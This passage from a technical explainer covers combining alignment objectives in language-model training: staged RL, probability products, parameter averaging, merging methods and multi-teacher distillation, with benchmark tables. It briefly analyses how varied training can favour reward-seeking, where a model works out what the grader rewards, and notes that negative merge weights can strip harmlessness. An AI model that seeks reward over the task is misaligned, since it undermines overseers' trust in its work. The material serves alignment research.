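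Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning in a baseline run, so the earlier stage and the reinforcement learning were both moving the model towards better alignment. The result is encouraging for developers who include good alignment data early, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain after a later stage whose rewards favoured bad behaviour.

### A possible cost of varied training

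Mixing many domains may also affect which general habits a model learns, such as reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that with enough variety it can dominate even when it is rare at the start.

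Suppose a habit suited to one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Both earn full reward, and each update adds 0.1 to the log-weight of every strategy that succeeds. After 100 updates in a single environment, both have gained 10 and the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own such habit, each habit gains 1, while reward-seeking gains 10 because it works everywhere. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as common as any of the habits.

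The problem in this example comes from the variety of environments. Training on the ten environments one after another would give the same totals as mixing them, so staging would avoid the problem only if it also used fewer environments. For the same reason, variety also favours good general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully, as long as they earn as much reward.

There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and found no increase in reward-seeking. It did not vary the number of environments, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety.

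## Training separate models and combining them

Developers can avoid gradient conflict by training a separate model for each objective. They can then combine the models by multiplying their probabilities, averaging their parameters, or training a new model to imitate them all.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose each model $\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for its own reward $r_i$, and all the models share a reference model and a drift penalty $\beta$. Each one then has the closed form behind DPO, with its own normalizing factor $Z_i$. Raise each model's probability to its weight $w_i$ and multiply the results. If the weights sum to one,

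$$\prod_i\pi_i^{w_i}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_iw_ir_i\Big)\prod_iZ_i^{-w_i}.$$

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so renormalizing removes it. The result is the best model for the weighted reward, and a developer can change the weights without retraining. If the weights sum to a number $W$ other than 1, the product needs an extra factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-W}$, as *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows.

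In the paracetamol example for staged training, with $\beta=1$, the model trained only on helpfulness gave the bare figure 73% of the time and the model trained only on harmlessness gave it 12% of the time. Both refused otherwise. Combining them with equal weights gives $\sqrt{0.73\times0.12}\approx0.30$ for the figure and $\sqrt{0.27\times0.88}\approx0.49$ for refusal. After normalizing, the combined model gives the figure 38% of the time. Training on the averaged reward produces the same share, because the figure's rewards relative to refusal, +1 and −2, average −0.5, and $\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.38$. A plain average of the two probabilities would give 43%.

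Real models only come close to their optima. If every answer's log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of its optimal value, the combined model falls short by at most $2\beta\epsilon$ in penalized reward. But errors add up across tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token can reach 3 over a 300-token answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound on the loss is then 0.6.

The formula also applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, multiply the models' probabilities for the next token and choose the token with the largest product. The result can differ from the exact optimum. Suppose both models start with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40%. After A, one model gives the figure 99% of the time and the other refuses 99% of the time. After B, both give the same advice. Sampling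 from the token-by-token product starts with A 60% of the time, and choosing the largest product always starts with A. The exact optimum starts with A only 23% of the time, because the models' probabilities for what follows A overlap so little.

Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B models separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on the three objectives, multiplying the models' output probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. Training a single model with PPO on the weighted reward balanced harmlessness and humour better, but it needs a new run for each set of weights.

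Good weights are not obvious in advance. When Shi and colleagues gave a coding model, a safety model and a general model equal weights, the coding score was 22.0, lower than any of the three had alone. Weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 raised it to 45.1, above the coding model's 41.7. Weights can also be negative, which makes misuse easier. With a weight of 5 on a helpful model and −4 on a harmless one, the harmlessness score fell to −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpful model alone.

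### Averaging the parameters

Multiplying probabilities means running every model for every token. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper way to combine models trained on different rewards, which is to average their parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_iw_i\theta_i.$$

The merged model costs no more to run than one of the originals. To see why this can work, write each model as the shared starting point plus a change, $\theta_i=\theta_0+\Delta_i$. For small changes,

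$$\log\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}(y\mid x)\approx\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)+\Delta\cdot\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\Delta$, so averaging the changes averages the log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities.

The approximation gets worse as the models' weights move apart. In an extreme case, a tiny network computes $abx$ from its input $x$. One model has $a=b=1$ and another has $a=b=-1$. Both output $x$, but averaging their weights gives a model that outputs zero. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay close enough to avoid this.

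Averaging separately trained models can work worse than joint training even when both losses are simple and smooth. Let the helpfulness loss be $\tfrac12(9x^2+y^2)$ and the harmlessness loss $\tfrac12\big((x-1)^2+9(y-1)^2\big)$. Separate training ends at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the average, $(0.5,0.5)$, has a loss of 1.25 on each objective. Joint training with equal weights ends at $(0.1,0.9)$, where each loss is 0.45. Helpfulness depends mostly on $x$ and harmlessness mostly on $y$, but a plain average gives the two models equal weight on both parameters.

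Weighting each parameter by the curvature of each loss gives $(0.1,0.9)$ exactly. Fisher merging does this, using the Fisher information to estimate the curvature.

Rame and colleagues tested plain averaging on pairs of LLaMA-7B models, each trained with a different reward model. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two original models' scores and close to models trained on weighted rewards. Measured by the area between the trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better, averaging was slightly worse than training on weighted rewards for news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better for Reddit summaries (1.176 against 1.186). These tests were fairly easy because the paired rewards had similar aims. The summary rewards measured completeness and factual accuracy, and the reward models for most other text tasks all judged whether an answer was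 adequate. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, the best model for a weighted reward need not be any average of the separately trained ones.

### Merging models or mixing data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with joint training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one model on each group with DPO, then merged the five models. For joint training, they mixed the data in three ways: with hand-chosen proportions, with examples selected by ArmoRM's scores, and with Hummer, a method that limits conflict between datasets.

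Yang, Jin and colleagues tried twelve existing merging methods. The simplest ones average the models' parameters. TIES, DARE and DELLA first discard many of the changes training made to the parameters, either by size or partly at random. Task singular vector merging (TSVM) splits each layer's change into its main directions and makes the models' directions perpendicular to each other before adding them. Their own method, RESM, extends TSVM by weighting each model by its unusually large parameter changes and keeping a different number of directions in each layer.

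Eight tests of maths, science, general knowledge, coding and conversation measured helpfulness. For honesty, GPT-4 checked answers to 500 prompts for invented claims. The harmlessness score is the average of the percentage of safe answers on SaladBench and the percentage of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rather than refused. OR-Bench prompts sound harmful but are harmless. The overall gain is the average relative improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. All columns except the last are for Llama 3.

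| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Innocent prompts answered | Overall gain | Overall gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Weight average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded Soup | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% | −0.2% |
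| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| DELLA with TIES | 58.0 | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

The choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging models and mixing data. Gains on Llama 3 ranged from 0.5% to 15.0% across merging methods, and only TSVM and RESM clearly beat the best data mixture on both models. Plain averaging and Rewarded Soup scored below the best mixture on both. But the published Llama 3 averages for the Hummer mixture don't match its individual test scores, which imply a gain of about 8.8%. If that figure is correct, Rewarded Soup was slightly ahead of the Hummer mixture on Llama 3.

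The overall gain is also a poor guide to harmlessness. RESM's gain on Llama 3 came mostly from answering more innocent prompts. The starting model answered very few of these, so the relative improvement was large. RESM lowered the share of safe answers from 91.2% to 89.9%, while the Hummer mixture raised it to 92.1%. A developer most worried about harmful answers would choose the mixture. On Mistral, RESM did better than the mixture on both measures, with 84.3% safe answers against 81.9%, but every mixed or merged model was slightly less honest than the starting model.

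Much of the Llama 3 gain was possible without merging or careful mixing. The single model trained on data labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.7%, and three consecutive stages of DPO gained 12.2%. Honesty fell during those stages, from 56.0% after the first to 53.2% after the third. On a test with 500 prompts, differences of two or three points correspond to only 10 to 15 answers, so the ranking on honesty is uncertain.

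### Learning from several teachers

On-policy distillation trains one student model to match several specialists. The student writes an answer, and the training system sends it to the specialist for that prompt's domain, which acts as the teacher. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It supplies a probability for each token $y_t$ that the student wrote, given the text before it, and the token's advantage is

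$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

If the student assigns a token a probability of 20% and the teacher assigns it 60%, the advantage $a_t$ is $\ln3\approx1.10$, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead assigns it 5%, the advantage is −1.39 and the update makes it less likely. The average of $-a_t$ over tokens sampled from the student is the KL divergence from student to teacher.

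GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so distillation provides much more detailed feedback. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with twelve specialist teachers, gives this as the reason for not simply training on answers the teachers write.

Nvidia added the method to its staged training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for a model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Ordering the stages carefully had reduced forgetting but not eliminated it. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths, and preference training could weaken instruction following.

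Yang, Liu and colleagues distilled from three teachers after the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. The maths teacher was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so in maths the student was relearning what an earlier version of itself could do. The second teacher was that same fine-tuned model after preference training, and the third came from the stages just completed. All three teachers shared the student's starting point and vocabulary.

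Each update used 512 answers, and training usually converged in 40 to 50 steps. The table shows scores on ArenaHard v2.

| Training | Steps | Difficult requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

In a separate run on maths alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

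The 52 steps amount to about 27,000 student answers, which is little computation for a model of this size. But the comparison leaves out the computation used for the preference training that produced one of the teachers. Distillation saves computation mainly when the developer already has good teachers, as in a staged recipe. The later stages did not undo the gains, and the finished model scored 88.2 on difficult requests and 78.7 on creative writing.

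Reflection, an AI company, used only two teachers for its much larger Beam model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes them as an agentic expert for reasoning, coding and tool use, and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Reflection first fine-tuned the student on data from both experts, including answers the experts had written. The student still did not match both experts, so Reflection added distillation with 4,096 student answers per step, eight times as many as Nvidia used. It compared the student and teacher on every possible next token rather than only the one the student chose.

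| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student mostly kept both experts' abilities, with a clear loss on DeepSWE. This is good evidence that distillation can combine reasoning with conversational skill, but much weaker evidence about conflicts between helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and calibration, because Reflection had already trained the alignment expert on all four. Interference also occurred while training that expert. After training on tasks that required follow-up questions, it began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations,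 and Reflection had to penalize them.

Merging and distillation can also be combined. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that students struggle to learn from teachers with a different fine-tuning history, so it starts the student from a merge of the teachers to bring it closer to them. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses merging only for this purpose, because merging's gains on large language models are less reliable. Sources disagree on how much distillation adds. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which merging alone recovered most of the gains. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation from several teachers and Fisher merging optimize the same objective to second order. Similar results are therefore plausible when the models stay close together.

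### When the teachers disagree

Most recipes send each training prompt to one teacher, so the student never gets feedback from two teachers on the same answer. Reflection sends science prompts to the agentic expert and safety prompts to the alignment expert. A question about dangerous doses of paracetamol could belong to either set, and whoever sorts the prompts decides which teacher's answer the student learns. Nobody sorts prompts once the model is in use, so its reply to a new question depends on which kind of training prompt the question resembles.

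Reflection tested for this problem, which it calls "split-braining", by putting hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. Reasoning did not get significantly worse, but models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert would. A safety-relevant detail in a technical question might also be too weak a cue, although these tests did not examine that.

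Reflection uses both teachers for some prompts, choosing between them at random with equal probability for instruction following and long documents. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) shows what the student learns from such a mixture. For teachers $q_k$ with weights $w_k$,

$$\sum_kw_kD_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_k)=D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)-\log Z,\qquad \tilde q=\frac1Z\prod_kq_k^{w_k}.$$

The best student $p$ is therefore the weighted product of the teachers, as in the derivation for separately trained models.

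A product favours answers to which both teachers give a reasonable probability. Suppose the helpful teacher gives the bare figure 90% of the time, recommends a poisons line 9.9% and refuses 0.1%, while the harmless teacher gives the figure 0.1% of the time, recommends the poisons line 9.9% and refuses 90%. With equal weights, the product recommends the poisons line 62% of the time. A model trained on an even mixture of the teachers' answers would recommend it 9.9% of the time. But if both teachers almost never recommend the poisons line, the product gives the dangerous figure to nearly half the users and refuses nearly half.

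This calculation treats each answer as a single choice, but Nvidia's and Reflection's methods both score each token separately. They don't count how a token affects later disagreement between the teachers, so they can favour an opening after which the teachers disagree, like opening A above.

Teachers of different skills seem to disagree rarely. *Open-MOPD* (2026) had maths, coding and instruction-following teachers score the same student answers. The gap between their log-probabilities exceeded 0.83 on only 1% of tokens, and ignoring those tokens lowered the total score by 0.52 points. For harmlessness, though, 1% of tokens can matter a great deal, because a single token can decide whether an answer starts as a refusal.

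Teachers that never score the same answer can still interfere with each other, because their feedback updates the same student parameters. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) found such conflicts among maths, medicine and coding, and reduced them with a form of gradient surgery. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that instruction-following feedback varied several times as much as maths feedback and dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback helped, but fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well. Developers who use separate teachers therefore still need to choose weights.

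*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a rule for individual tokens on which the teachers disagree. The student follows the teacher for the token's domain only if doing so wouldn't move it noticeably away from the other teachers, and otherwise skips the token. Skipping avoids harm to either objective, but it leaves the student's behaviour unchanged on the tokens where the objectives conflict most. If the student already tends to give the bare figure, the rule won't correct it.
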